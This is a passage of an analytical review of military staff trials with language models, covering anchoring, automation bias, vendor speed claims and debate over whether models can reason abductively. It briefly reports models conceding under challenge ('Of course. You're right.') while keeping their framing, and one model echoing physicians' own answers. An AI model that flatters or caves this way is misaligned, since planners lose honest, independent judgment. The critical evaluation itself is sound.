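*Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes a different use of a model at the same college. Noll, an infantry major, was a student in Staff Group 6A, and McConnell teaches tactics at the college. The group had no intelligence officer and was about to start a practical exercise on intelligence collection. It received permission to use Claude, Anthropic's commercial model, with unclassified material outside the military's own AI systems.

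The exercise was set in March 2030, after signs that an enemy formation might be violating an exclusion zone. The students acted as a corps staff and had to judge which of five possible enemy courses of action was under way. The evidence arrived in 40 injects, scripted pieces of news that instructors feed into an exercise.

To prepare Claude, the group wrote "skills", which are files of instructions and examples for particular staff products such as a threat template, an intelligence estimate and a collection matrix. It also loaded the scenario documents into a project folder, added rules for the whole exercise, and kept a running memory so that Claude would not lose track across dozens of messages.

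The students then entered each inject word for word. Claude responded with a report on how the inject related to earlier ones, what it meant for the commander's questions and decisions, and how it changed the weight of evidence for each enemy course of action. About every ten injects, Claude built a spreadsheet of its analysis for the students to debate. When they disagreed, they challenged it to prove its assertions.

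The project's rules included these safeguards:

- stay with the supplied sources and cite them explicitly
- stop and ask when information is missing, ambiguous or contradictory
- recommend a better method if one exists, and explain why

Noll and McConnell present the rules as a way to free the model from sycophancy and hallucination. They did not run the exercise without the rules, so how much the rules helped is unknown. The citation rule is probably the most valuable, because a student can check a citation without being an intelligence specialist.

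The collection-matrix skill requires Claude to ask for the commander's priority questions and the places the staff wants to watch before it builds anything. This keeps Claude from inventing them, but it has an easily missed weakness, which is that the collection plan starts from somebody's existing view of where the enemy will go.

### The argument over the bridging equipment

After 40 injects, Claude estimated a 60 to 65 percent chance of an envelopment at Lop Buri and a 30 to 35 percent chance that the enemy's main attack would come at Tak Fa. It gave the remaining possibilities less than 5 percent each. Air defense units and a large column of vehicles were moving toward the Lop Buri approach. Heavy bridging equipment, electronic listening gear and the position of the rocket artillery pointed to Tak Fa.

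In the one specific disagreement that Noll and McConnell report, Claude gave the bridging equipment less weight than the students did. They could have corrected the weighting at once, but they let Claude continue with its own assessment to see which view later evidence would support.

Noll and McConnell describe this as the model misrepresenting a data point. It may have been, but Claude listed the bridging first among the evidence for Tak Fa in its final report and argued that an enemy would not commit such equipment to a mere holding attack. The dispute was about how much weight the bridging deserved. Claude's figures amount to odds of roughly 1.9 to 1 for Lop Buri, so if the bridging should have favored Tak Fa by a further factor of two, the two courses would have been about equally likely. Noll and McConnell do not say which course the enemy was actually following, so we can't tell whether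 Claude or the students had the better judgement.

Keeping Claude's view separate was a good decision. If the students had overwritten its weights, the model's next report would have repeated their own opinion back to them. A fully independent comparison would also have required the students to write down their own estimate before reading Claude's, but Noll and McConnell describe no such step. The bridging dispute shows that the students did not simply accept what they read, but not how often Claude's estimate influenced them without their noticing.

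Claude's reports also built on one another, so an early misjudgement could have carried forward through the memory, much as the ferry assumption passed between agents. This may not have happened, since *DERELAB* found very little anchoring when models revised conclusions as new facts arrived. The students could have checked by giving all 40 injects at once to a fresh copy of Claude without the earlier reports. If its probabilities were similar, the sequence probably made little difference.

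The exercise also constrained the analysis by supplying the five enemy courses of action. In its final report, Claude suggested that the enemy might be preparing to exploit success on either axis, with a reserve following whichever attack broke through first. The probability table had no row for that possibility and assigned nearly all of the probability to Lop Buri and Tak Fa, so a reader who looked only at the table would have missed the report's most interesting idea. The report did advise both friendly divisions to prepare for a main attack.

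### Who could judge the estimate

The students caught the bridging issue because an infantry officer knows roughly what heavy bridging is for. Judging how much to trust a radar track, or what a particular listening device implies, takes someone who works with such reports. The group had no such person, which is why it turned to Claude and also why it could not know how many weaker judgements it had accepted.

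In the U.S. Army's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force*, an official recalls an AI-generated test question that relied on an outdated manual. The person preparing the test caught this simple factual error only because they knew the subject well.

Weist and Kepley concluded from their trial that the IPOE agent could fill a gap in intelligence expertise, because its text aligned closely with the human staff's analysis. But a staff that lacked an intelligence officer would have no human analysis to compare with the agent's estimate.

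Noll and McConnell plan to go further by having one copy of Claude act as chief of staff and assign work to eight specialist agents. It must consult the intelligence agent before the maneuver agent, since planners need to understand the threat first. This order follows doctrine, but it also makes the first enemy estimate an input to nearly everything the other agents write, so a human specialist would help most at that step.

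The article concludes that the exercise improved the students' critical thinking and understanding of intelligence collection. This is the participants' impression. The back-and-forth they describe could well have helped them learn, but they report no test scores or comparison with a group that worked without Claude.

### The claim that mission analysis ran 36 percent faster

The most widely advertised figure for speed comes from a larger program, Thunderforge. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for the project. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Thunderforge would provide AI-assisted planning tools, first to Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, using Scale AI's agents and software from Anduril and Microsoft.

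Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page for an eBook, says that reliable AI agents can cut strategic and operational planning time by 36 percent. *Media Monitor (2026)*, a Newsroom America summary of a Breaking Defense item about the same eBook, applies the figure only to mission analysis. It says that "a leading defense research organization" found that planning teams completed this step 36 percent faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups.

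Neither description identifies the testing organization, the number of planners, their task or who judged the output. Scale AI leads Thunderforge and has a stake in the result, so for now the figure is best treated as the vendor's claim.

The two versions also describe different savings. If mission analysis takes a third of a staff's planning time and the other steps take as long as before, finishing it in 36 percent less time cuts total planning time by only 12 percent. The phrase "36 percent faster" is ambiguous too. A ten-hour job would take 6.4 hours if the time fell by 36 percent, but about 7.4 hours if the staff worked at 1.36 times its former speed.

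If the description of control groups is accurate, this was a better design than the Leavenworth contest because it compared planning teams with other planning teams. The saving was smaller than the 60 percent at Leavenworth. This may be because whole teams still had to read, discuss and agree on the output, but without the report that is a guess.

Speed has some value of its own, since a brigade that finishes early gives its battalions more time to prepare. But Wilcox and Pfaff warn that using generative AI merely to speed up legacy processes will waste its potential, and speed is a particularly poor guide to anchoring. A team can save time because the model types up task lists or because nobody questions the draft's account of the problem, and the recorded time doesn't show which happened. If one staff at Kell spends an hour arguing over whether the division meant a bridge or a crossing,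 it will record the slower time, and raters who see only the finished slides may give it no credit for that hour.

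## When Marine Corps students turned to the model

In the Leavenworth trials, the model's task was set before the exercise began, whereas a few students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College could choose when to use a language model. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) reports that these students used it most during mission analysis and were more enthusiastic about it when working outside their own specialty. If real headquarters behave the same way, staffs will consult models most while defining the problem, and the people asking will often be those least able to check the answers.

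### Five exercises, four with a model

The college held five planning exercises in the 2024–25 academic year and gave a small number of students access to the tool in four of them. Chapa, a faculty member, and Cantu, a graduate, used student surveys and the vendor's records of usage rates as evidence.

Planning team members were "far more likely" to use the tool early in the process, especially in mission analysis. The few who kept using it in later steps rated its answers more highly. Chapa and Cantu suggest that these students got better results because they persisted, but the students may instead have persisted because they got good answers early.

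The article doesn't give the number of students, prompts or survey replies, so "far more likely" could mean twice or ten times as likely. But the vendor's records don't depend on memory, so the general pattern is more believable than most participants' impressions.

The finding about specialties seems to rest more on what students told the faculty. An Army artillery officer said the model was much more attractive to someone working in logistics or information planning, because it could supply basic knowledge of an unfamiliar field. Early in the year the teams were small, and students often had to fill jobs outside their specialties. The last exercise had much larger staffs, so many students worked in their own field. They saw little need for the model and often found its answers redundant.

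Expertise may not be the only explanation. Chapa and Cantu report that in the months before the last exercise, most participants struggled to get useful output and enthusiasm gave way to frustration. The larger staffs in that exercise also gave each student more colleagues to ask. A fairer test would have randomly assigned students in the same exercise to jobs inside or outside their specialty.

### Who was asking, and what

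Chapa and Cantu report the two patterns separately and don't say how much of the use in mission analysis came from students working outside their specialty. If students sent 100 prompts during an exercise, 60 of them in mission analysis and 60 from students working outside their specialty, the overlap could be anywhere from 20 to 60 prompts. The actual overlap was probably substantial, since the small teams put many students in unfamiliar jobs, but only a breakdown of the vendor's records could show its size.

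The content of the prompts matters too. An artillery officer acting as the logistics planner might ask what a logistics estimate normally contains, and the answer would do little to frame the problem. But suppose the officer on the Kell staff asks how many river crossings a brigade can keep supplied, and the model recommends concentrating on one. The officer can't judge this advice and writes in the running estimate, "The brigade can sustain only one crossing." The rest of the staff reads this as a limit set by its logistics section. The staff has now lost the option of two crossings, even though nobody asked the model for a problem statement.

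Aich's *Leading Adaptation at the Point of Friction* lends some support to the worry about checking. Aich teaches at the Expeditionary Warfare School, a Marine Corps course for more junior officers, and helped lead a 2025–26 elective there in which students built their own AI planning tools. Of 23 volunteers, 13 finished, and ten of their tools were good enough to use in planning exercises. Students with a weaker grasp of planning often struggled to recognize bad output, and some AI products looked polished and plausible but contained subtle, operationally significant flaws.

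Aich gives no example of such a flaw and doesn't say how many students missed one. The observation is about general planning skill, while the artillery officer lacked knowledge of one field, but either gap would make a wrong answer harder to spot. The students had at least learned the planning process by hand before the elective began. Augier and Porchia, in *AI in Military Education*, warn that officers who rely on AI for analysis or planning get less practice with ambiguity and may lack judgment as a result.

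### Hermes, and a warning from 2023

An earlier exercise at another Marine school gives a better idea of what planners ask. Jensen and Tadross (2023), in *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning*, describe Hermes, an experimental model that a volunteer team from Scale AI built for students at the School of Advanced Warfighting. The students had to design military activities and investments across a region to deter an adversary without fighting. The team trained the students to question the model, tracked their questions and held informal discussions about their experience.

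Many of the questions concerned economics and politics, such as regional trade links, election dates and China's Belt and Road infrastructure projects. Others concerned the adversary's doctrine, such as how a particular country uses diesel submarines. Jensen and Tadross say that Hermes was outstanding at doctrinal questions that helped students develop adversary courses of action. Hermes therefore contributed to the enemy estimate, even though students mostly asked it for information.

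They also warn that relying solely on a model's output without a trained user "risks confirmation bias". A model could produce this bias without making any factual mistakes. Suppose a student suspects that the adversary will impose a blockade and spends an hour asking how blockades work. The answers may all be accurate, but by the end the blockade is a detailed plan and the alternatives are still one line each. Jensen and Tadross want planners to treat their core assumptions as hypotheses and use the model to try to falsify them. In this case, the student should also ask what the adversary would be doing now if it did not intend to impose a blockade.

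The choice of documents can also steer the answers. Scale AI's team loaded Hermes with doctrine, open-source intelligence and academic literature on deterrence. That was sensible for a deterrence exercise, but a student who doubted that deterrence was the right way to see the problem would have had less material to draw on.

Jensen and Tadross did not compare plans made with and without Hermes, and Tadross worked for Scale AI, so the article is better evidence of how students used the model than of whether it helped. The school expanded its use of models the next year, and *The classroom is a battle lab* (Jensen, 2024) reports that tailored models helped students develop future scenarios and guides for writing the commander's intent. A model's framing of the problem in these scenarios or guides can affect both the plans and the later test of their suitability.

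### Widening ideas, or ignoring the tool

Chapa and Cantu see heavy use of the model in mission analysis as a good sign. They describe mission analysis as the stage where divergent thinking, the search for new ideas, is easiest to see. Convergent thinking, which sorts those ideas into coherent groups, becomes more prominent later. A model's suggestion of a second crossing would help a staff fixated on the bridge see the problem more broadly.

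But a model can broaden each person's ideas while making the group's ideas more alike. *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people who used language models collectively produced less varied ideas than people who used other aids. The model might give four planners at Kell the same idea, new to each of them. Nobody at the college measured whether this happened. Chapa and Cantu say they judged success by whether students wrestled with the tool and began to see what it could add, not by the quality of the plans.

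Another, simpler reason to doubt that the model anchored many of the students' problem framings is that they often settled questions and refined products by talking to one another instead of using it. If a planning team works out its problem without consulting a model, the model can't anchor the team unless one of its answers reaches the team unlabeled, as in the Kell logistics estimate.

Engagement was even lower in a British experiment. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that the simulation company CAE developed with guidance from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Ten CAE employees with no military experience protected a simulated site by sending a drone, a guard, a patrol boat and other units to deal with threats. Each did two runs with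 the assistant and two without.

Participants asked the assistant about one substantive question per run, and it did not help them resolve more threats.

| | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Threats resolved, 5-threat run | 80% | 76% |
| Threats resolved, 14-threat run | 42% | 41% |
| Threats investigated, 5-threat run | 100% | 96% |
| Threats investigated, 14-threat run | 84% | 67% |

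Only the last difference between the columns was statistically significant. On that measure, people using the assistant left about two more of the fourteen threats uninvestigated. Price and colleagues blame distraction, because eye tracking showed that participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's text and less time watching the simulation.

These participants did not ignore the assistant completely, so it could still have anchored them. It displayed suggestions without being asked, and Price and colleagues don't report how often anyone followed them. The suggestions were based on a plan for the whole scenario, which another model had written at the start and participants never saw. In a planning tool, the same design could pass on a frame that the staff had no chance to read. Otherwise the study has little to do with mission analysis, because the experimenters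 had already defined the problem and the task was simple enough for novices.

### Required checkpoints

Chapa and Cantu want planning teams to stop treating the model as an optional extra. They propose prompt templates, training and required checkpoints, including at initial mission analysis, course-of-action comparison and risk assessment. Teams that ignore the model are accidentally protected from anchoring on its output, and these changes would end that protection. The changes would also be easier to impose now than in 2024 because the Marine Corps has adopted GenAI.mil, which the service's AI lead described to DefenseScoop as the first true enterprise solution for Marines to use generative AI.

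The proposal is unclear about what a team must do at a checkpoint. Chapa and Cantu recommend in one place that planners compare their own analysis with the model's, but elsewhere they say that templates should require teams to "incorporate AI outputs". In the conclusion, the model's role is to test assumptions. A staff that only has to compare the analyses can reject everything the model wrote, but under a requirement to incorporate its output, a team that had correctly found the output redundant would still have to put some of it on a slide.

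Order matters too, as it did for the shoppers who read an AI summary before the reviews. In one experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people saw an anchor number either before or after background information about the quantity they had to estimate. The anchor influenced their estimates more when it came first. Those estimates were on average 51 percent as far from the anchor as the true value was, compared with 68 percent when the anchor came second.

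Qin and colleagues found something similar when they asked 60 people to come up with arguments supporting health claims. Half used GPT-4 from the start, while the others had to write three ideas before they could open it. The first group's ideas were more like the model's, with a similarity score of 0.90 against 0.65. Part of this gap was built into the experiment, because the second group wrote three ideas before seeing any of the model's. But a staff that also wrote first would benefit in practice, because it would have its own problem statement on paper before reading another. The order made no significant difference to how varied each person's ideas were.

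As with the pathology experts, writing an answer first protects only partially. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who had been right on their own kept their answer 64.6 percent of the time when the model's advice was wrong. They kept it 35 percent of the time if they thought a source cited by the model supported its answer, and 92 percent of the time if they did not. Some may have judged the source generously because the answer had already persuaded them. Citations can falsely reassure a staff in a similar way, since they support individual claims and not the way the problem is framed.

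*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomized trial with 70 physicians, is the best evidence against always having people do their own analysis before they see the model's. The physicians scored 85 percent on diagnostic cases when they saw the model's analysis first and 82 percent when they saw it after doing their own, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the model-first group scored about nine points higher. Physicians without AI scored 75 percent and the model alone scored 87 percent, so moving toward the model's answer was usually a good idea. Nobody has comparable scores for problem statements, so a staff can't assume that the model's is usually better than its own.

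The same trial showed a problem with asking the model for a second opinion. Physicians in that group gave the model their own answers along with the case, and the model was instructed to analyze the case independently first. In a sample of 29 cases per group, its diagnoses still included all three of the physician's 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when it had seen only the case. Everett and colleagues did this analysis after the trial, but the gap is very large. A military staff that gives the model its own problem statement and asks for a second opinion may get back mostly what it already thought.

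A good checkpoint would therefore keep the staff's analysis and the model's independent. Someone outside the planning team could give the model the order and the intelligence reports, but none of the staff's analysis, and withhold the result until the staff had written its own problem statement and assumptions. The staff would then compare the two and record what it changed and why. In a separate trial, British planners who spoke first followed part of this procedure. If the staff at Kell wrote "the bridge" and the model wrote "more than one crossing", the staff would have to discuss the difference.

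A checkpoint that begins with the model's draft may look the same in the final briefing as one that begins with the staff's own, and a staff with two hours left will be tempted to start with the model's. A planning tool could prevent this by keeping the model's draft locked until the staff had saved its own. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, the button that displayed the AI stayed disabled until participants in the second group had saved their three ideas.

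The saved versions would also show whether several teams' problem statements became more alike after each team read the model's draft, which the Marine Corps evidence does not measure. Marine Corps University may be well placed to try this. *The Next School of War* (Jensen and Tracy, 2026) describes a shift there toward a classified curriculum that includes wargames and experiments with AI.

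## The Army War College games of July 2025

In July 2025 the Army War College in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, discouraged a planning team from using its language model at the start of a war game. The team turned to the model as soon as it could, and got stuck on a plan that would not work. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes this game and a policy exercise from the same month. It cites the game as evidence that people anchor on what models write, and the exercise as evidence that models cannot reason their way to a possibility nobody has mentioned. The first claim is better supported than the second.

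### A plan that ignored its resources

The game used a Pacific scenario and took place on 18 July, during a course for officers on the staffs of theater armies, the headquarters that oversee Army forces across a region. One team had Donovan, Scale AI's system for military users, running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organizers let the team use it during operational design, the joint forces' counterpart of Army design methodology, and its members immediately asked it for solutions.

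Donovan's first recommendation looked valid but did not account for resource limits. The players realized this thirty minutes into the game, but one still deferred to the model, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the episode delayed necessary adjustments and nearly made the team lose.

This is a more direct observation of anchoring than anything in the Leavenworth or Marine Corps accounts, but it is unclear what the team anchored on. It could have been the plan itself or the plan's unstated assumption that the force had enough resources.

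Wilcox and Metcalf don't say which resource ran short, so suppose that Donovan recommended flying three air defense batteries to outlying islands within ten days, but the theater had aircraft for only two. A team anchored on the plan would try to make it work, perhaps by sending the third battery by sea. A team anchored on the assumption might drop the plan and write another that needs just as many aircraft, because nobody has written down how many are available. The second team's problem is deeper because its problem statement still omits the shortage, which is part of what stands between the team and its goal.

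The account fits anchoring on the plan, since the team kept to it for half an hour and was slow to change it. The assumption probably did harm because the draft left it unstated. If the draft had stated that aircraft were available for three batteries, a logistics officer could have checked it. At least some of the players dropped the assumption once they noticed the shortage, but the article doesn't report whether their next plan stayed within the limit.

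The remark about the machine is closer to automation bias than to anchoring, because the team had already found the flaw and the player let the model's approval outweigh that finding. Only one player made the remark. It could mean that Donovan had recommended the plan, or that someone had asked Donovan whether the plan was feasible and it had answered yes. The second would be worse, because Donovan was poorly equipped to judge that.

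### What the college already knew about Donovan

War gamers at the college had used Donovan in a weeklong, secret-level game in late May. Wilcox and Pfaff report that it had no built-in ability to calculate, so it guessed when asked for a movement time. It also could not recall earlier rounds unless someone managed its memory. The program that paid for the licenses could not pay for further development, so Donovan's performance did not improve.

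The July team was therefore asking for plans from a system with a known weakness in arithmetic. That may explain the flaw, but Donovan could also have ignored the limits because nobody had supplied them. A calculator would fix the arithmetic but would not supply missing limits.

Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, uses John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles and mysteries. Puzzles have a right answer, which more data and computing power can often help find. Mysteries, such as an enemy's intent, may have an answer that nobody can recognize with confidence. Whether three batteries fit into the available aircraft is a puzzle, so the July mistake was fairly easy to expose. If the plan had rested on a wrong guess about Chinese intentions, thirty minutes of play might not have exposed the error.

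A staff can ask how any plan, however strange, would cope with a shortage of supplies. That remains true even if AI becomes "genuinely innovative" at strategy and hard for commanders to understand, as an article in War on the Rocks predicts. A plan that looks impossible might then be brilliant, which could justify the player's trust in the machine. Pfaff repeats a historical example from two writers who take this view. In the Vicksburg campaign, General Grant left his supply lines behind, against accepted principles, and won. But Grant knew what he was giving up, and a plan that simply omits supplies doesn't reflect such a decision.

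The war game exposed the flaw on 18 July, but a game can do this only if an umpire notices such things. War Room, the War College's online journal, describes a Taiwan game in which students used a model to help write their plans and instructors used one to help judge them. In the first run, the instructors let the model choose its own criteria, and it chose risk against decisiveness, integration across domains, and work with allies. None of these directly measures whether a force has enough ammunition, although the instructors found that questions such as how many rounds were on Guam kept coming up. They reviewed and adjusted the model's results, so they could still have caught an impossible plan. Without that review, a plan like the one on 18 July might have scored well.

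### Waiting without writing anything down

The organizers had discouraged early use because of what they learned in previous trials. Wilcox and Metcalf also generally recommend that people think about a problem before "running it by" a model. Their own case suggests that a delay achieves little by itself. The article doesn't say what the team did while it waited. If the team produced no plan and no list of resources, Donovan's recommendation was still the first complete answer it had.

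Even writing down three ideas first, as some of Qin and colleagues' participants did, might not have saved the July team, because rough plans often skip the arithmetic too. A one-page list of available ships, aircraft, fuel and munitions would have been more useful. In the invented example, comparing the three that the plan needs with the two available takes about a minute.

That list would have worked even if the team had opened Donovan first, because an independent figure matters more than the order of work for a countable shortage. The order matters more when choosing the problem, since there is no inventory to consult.

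The delay may still have helped. Wilcox and Metcalf describe no team that had Donovan from the start, and such a team might have done worse.

They also advise users to stop and work without the machine whenever it begins to weaken their understanding of the plan. But people may not notice this happening. "The machine said it was okay" would be a good warning sign, because the speaker is defending the plan by citing its source. A chief of staff who heard it could ask the speaker to explain where the third battery's aircraft would come from. Wilcox and Metcalf want staff officers to "own" their plans for much the same reason, since officers have to brief them and live with the consequences.

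### Taiwan, and who left it out

In the other event, on 1 July, Army strategists in their basic course had to develop US policy positions in response to a Chinese cyber-attack, again with Donovan available. They left Taiwan out of their proposals throughout the exercise, and Donovan's output did not mention it.

The omission could matter a great deal. A cyber-attack might be an isolated act of coercion or an attempt to slow the US response to a blockade of Taiwan. Sanctions could make sense in the first case but be a distraction in the second.

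Donovan does not seem to have supplied this narrow frame. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan. The lead facilitator connected the omission with the news, not the model, remarking that student proposals had been failing to address Taiwan ever since it stopped being a popular news topic. If eight groups in ten leave Taiwan out anyway, one more group doing so while using a model is almost no evidence of the model's influence.

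So the students had a gap in their understanding, and the model did not correct it. If a staff has the same gap as the model, writing its own draft first would not help. The staff needs someone who knows the region, or a routine of asking what else the adversary might be trying to do.

The students' final proposal was also far less aggressive than Donovan's initial recommendation. This is evidence that they did not simply defer to the machine, and it weakens the article's later suggestion that they show what happens when planners treat a model's output as authoritative.

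The students' milder response doesn't rule out anchoring. As in the wheel-of-fortune study, people can end up well away from an anchor and still be closer to it than they would have been without it. The students might have been milder still without Donovan. They could also have accepted that the question was how hard to hit back and rejected only Donovan's answer.

### Whether a model could have thought of Taiwan

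Wilcox and Metcalf draw a much broader conclusion from the exercise, that generative AI is incapable of abductive reasoning. The argument predates the July exercise, which served as an illustration of it. Hunter and Bowen (2024) argued in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* that war demands abductive logic, that machine learning relies on inductive logic, and that no amount of data or computing power can turn one into the other. Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, an article Wilcox co-wrote in May 2025, repeated the claim. It describes inductive logic as deciding from predictions based on earlier observation, and abductive logic as "deciding in the face of the unknown and unknowable".

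Philosophers usually mean something more modest by abduction. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language models, quotes the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's version. Someone observes a surprising fact that would be a matter of course if a certain hypothesis were true, so there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. The survey divides this process into generating possible explanations and selecting the best one.

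The missing step on 1 July fits this pattern well. China has attacked American networks, which would be unsurprising if it were preparing to move against Taiwan. So there is reason to suspect that it is preparing to do so.

Peirce's version of abduction doesn't require the hypothesis to be new, and this one wasn't. People have written about a Chinese attack on Taiwan for decades, and any large model trained on public text will have learned from much of that writing. Wilcox and Metcalf show that nothing in the scenario or the papers suggested Taiwan, but they don't establish their claim that nothing in "the model parameters" would have. The exercise therefore shows that the model failed to suggest a familiar possibility. The students failed to suggest it too, though nobody disputes that they are capable of abduction.

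The wording of the students' prompts probably mattered too, but Wilcox and Metcalf quote none of them. A request for a policy response to a cyber-attack treats the attack as the problem, and models often answer the problem as given. Asking what China might be trying to achieve would have invited the hypothesis directly. This would be easy to test by giving GPT-4o the same scenario twenty times with each request and counting how often Taiwan appears. If it appears often with the second request, the model could produce the idea and the students had asked the wrong question. If it almost never appears, Wilcox and Metcalf would have a much better case, at least about GPT-4o.

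GPT-4o was also an old model by the time the article came out. Salimi and colleagues compared it with GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken.

| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining an unlikely outcome (share of answers preferred to a crowd worker's) | 56.0% | 84.0% |
| Proposing three diagnoses (share with a correct one among them) | 59.0% | 63.0% |
| Ranking diagnoses supplied in advance (share with the correct one in the top three) | 96.7% | 98.7% |
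| Identifying the culprit in a murder story | 68.0% | 60.8% |

The largest gain was in explaining unlikely outcomes, probably the closest of these tasks to the one on 1 July, although an AI judge decided which explanations were better. Progress on the other tasks was small, and the newer model did worse on the murder stories, on which people average 92.1 percent. *Counter-Hypothesis Generation* (2026) also found notable limitations in advanced reasoning models when they had to form new hypotheses after the context changed.

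In the two diagnosis tasks, both models were very good at ranking explanations that someone else had listed but much weaker at producing the list. If planning works the same way, a model might well rate Taiwan as important once an officer had mentioned it, yet fail to mention it first. That would be a real weakness in a planning assistant, and it suggests a more useful criticism than Wilcox and Metcalf's claim that the design of such models rules out abduction altogether. The weakness is a matter of degree, and a large improvement on one of the tasks is hard to reconcile with their claim.

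Zahavy (2026) makes a more ambitious version of the argument in *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper that uses Einstein's general relativity as its case study. It argues that language models are structurally incapable of making the leap to new premises when there is little data to learn from. Even if that were right, a model would not need to make such a leap to connect a Chinese cyber-attack with Taiwan.

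Pfaff, who wrote the earlier Donovan article with Wilcox, takes nearly the opposite view, that AI-enabled systems are particularly valuable in supporting abductive reasoning. In the monograph's opening example, a model detects that enemy vehicles are too far apart for a defense and too irregularly spaced for an attack. Soldiers suggest that the formation could be a feint or could be protecting something valuable, and they set the model to look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either explanation. The example is fictional, but it is plausible that a model could find the surprising fact and soldiers could supply the hypotheses, without depending on the model for both. On 1 July neither the students nor Donovan supplied the hypothesis, so there was no basis for a search like the one in the example.

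### Newer models take the college's examination

The War College later gave stronger models the oral examination that its students, mostly senior officers, take after their core courses. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that faculty panels examined ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2, and that all four passed. Claude averaged an A and the others a B+. The eight examiners knew they were grading machines. Metcalf was one of them, so the study is not entirely independent of the July account.

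Boyce and colleagues say their findings support Wilcox and Metcalf on abductive reasoning. This is hard to follow, because they also say the examination tests "something closer to abductive reasoning" than ordinary benchmarks do, and the models passed it. In retelling the Taiwan case, they say the topic was missing from the "scenario training data", which blurs the difference between what the students gave Donovan and what GPT-4o had learned. Their own results make it less likely that GPT-4o lacked knowledge of the topic. When examiners let the models choose a regional command to discuss, they all chose Indo-Pacific Command, probably because there is so much public material on that region.

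Some models avoided naming adversaries. Gemini described Chinese activities in detail but did not use the word "China" until an examiner pressed it. A similar tendency is not a very convincing explanation for Donovan's silence about Taiwan, because Donovan had just recommended a more aggressive response to China than the students wanted.

The examiners' observations about follow-up questions are more relevant to the 18 July game. All four models tended to back down when challenged. Claude answered a challenge about a planning error with "Of course. You're right." But one panel found that ChatGPT kept returning to deterrence theory, and examiners had trouble steering it away from an answer once it had settled on one. A model might therefore concede a detail but keep its framing of the problem, and so seem more open to correction than it is.

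If Donovan changed its answers as easily, "The machine said it was okay" was an even weaker defense than it sounded, because the player could probably have got the opposite answer by typing in the number of aircraft.

### The comparison that is missing

Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge that their evidence is "anecdotal and experiential", and that it concerns people untrained in these systems and models that have not yet improved. They report no comparison group for either event, so the thirty minutes on 18 July are hard to interpret. A team that had written its own flawed plan might have taken just as long to find the mistake, and its author might have defended it more stubbornly than anyone defended Donovan's. The article's firmer statements, such as that the lesson of the game "is clear", seem inconsistent with its caution about the evidence.

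Scale AI, which sells Donovan, also says in its short policy paper *Agentic Warfare* that AI-enabled war games have produced "too little comparative evidence". The paper recommends that the Department of War compare staffs with and without AI tools in every major war game that uses AI, measuring planning speed, the quality of courses of action, the identification of risks and performance under pressure.

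Two groups would be enough to show whether the tool helps on those measures. Testing whether it helps to delay using the tool would require a third group that writes its own problem statement and resource list first. The organizers could plant an aircraft shortage in the scenario and record when each team first mentions it and whether its next plan still needs the missing aircraft.

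## A brigade's machine-extracted tasks and assumptions at Fort Polk

Nine months after the War College games, a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI tools in one of the Army's most realistic exercises. Its staff wrote the plans by hand, which avoided the War College team's mistake, but freely used AI to draft mission analysis. Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, who served on that staff, defend this approach in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. They consider extracting tasks and assumptions from an order mostly clerical work. Some of it is, but an implied task or an assumption already reflects a view of the problem, and readers can easily overlook one that the draft omits.

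### Three orders in about 23 hours each

The exercise took place at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where visiting brigades fight a resident opposing force nicknamed Geronimo. The captains don't say when it happened, but their commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, told reporters in June that the brigade had gone there in April 2026, according to the transcript *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (Wright, 2026). *101st Rakkasan Soldiers Integrate Unmanned Systems During Live Fire at JRTC* (Veravazquez, 2026) shows footage of the brigade's live-fire exercise there on 20 April.

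When the division's order arrived, the staff gave it to an AI tool along with supporting documents. The tool listed specified and implied tasks, limits on the brigade's freedom of action, command relationships and deadlines. Officers interpreted and checked the list, and the brigade sent its battalions a complete warning order within an hour. (Bell told reporters it took under half an hour. He may have been describing a different one of the three orders.)

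A second tool turned the documents into a structured draft of the mission analysis, which the staff then refined. The operations officer went into the mission analysis briefing with a working product instead of a folder of marked-up notes.

The plans officer, the commander and the operations officer worked out the courses of action by hand at the map. In one case, twelve hours into planning, the plans officer put on a headset and described a defensive operation for about twenty minutes while a transcription tool recorded it. Thirty minutes later, a model had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order.

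The brigade produced three complete orders this way, each in roughly 23 hours. The Army expects a headquarters to use no more than a third of the available time and leave the rest to subordinate units, so an order that takes 23 hours to produce meets that rule if the operation starts at least 69 hours after the division's order arrives. Bell said the battalions had their orders for the defense 72 hours ahead of time, whereas brigades there normally publish theirs just as Geronimo's reconnaissance begins. The battalions put in all their planned obstacles and then added more, and the defense held.

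The captains believe that most brigade staffs are much slower, which is plausible, but they give no figures for other brigades or for their own staff without the tools. The successful defense is also weak evidence that the mission analysis was good. The brigade brought more than 500 drones, and Geronimo never found its command posts, so the staff could plan without interruption. A badly mistaken reading of the division's order would probably have caused visible trouble, but one that was slightly too narrow might not have.

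### Where the brigade drew the line

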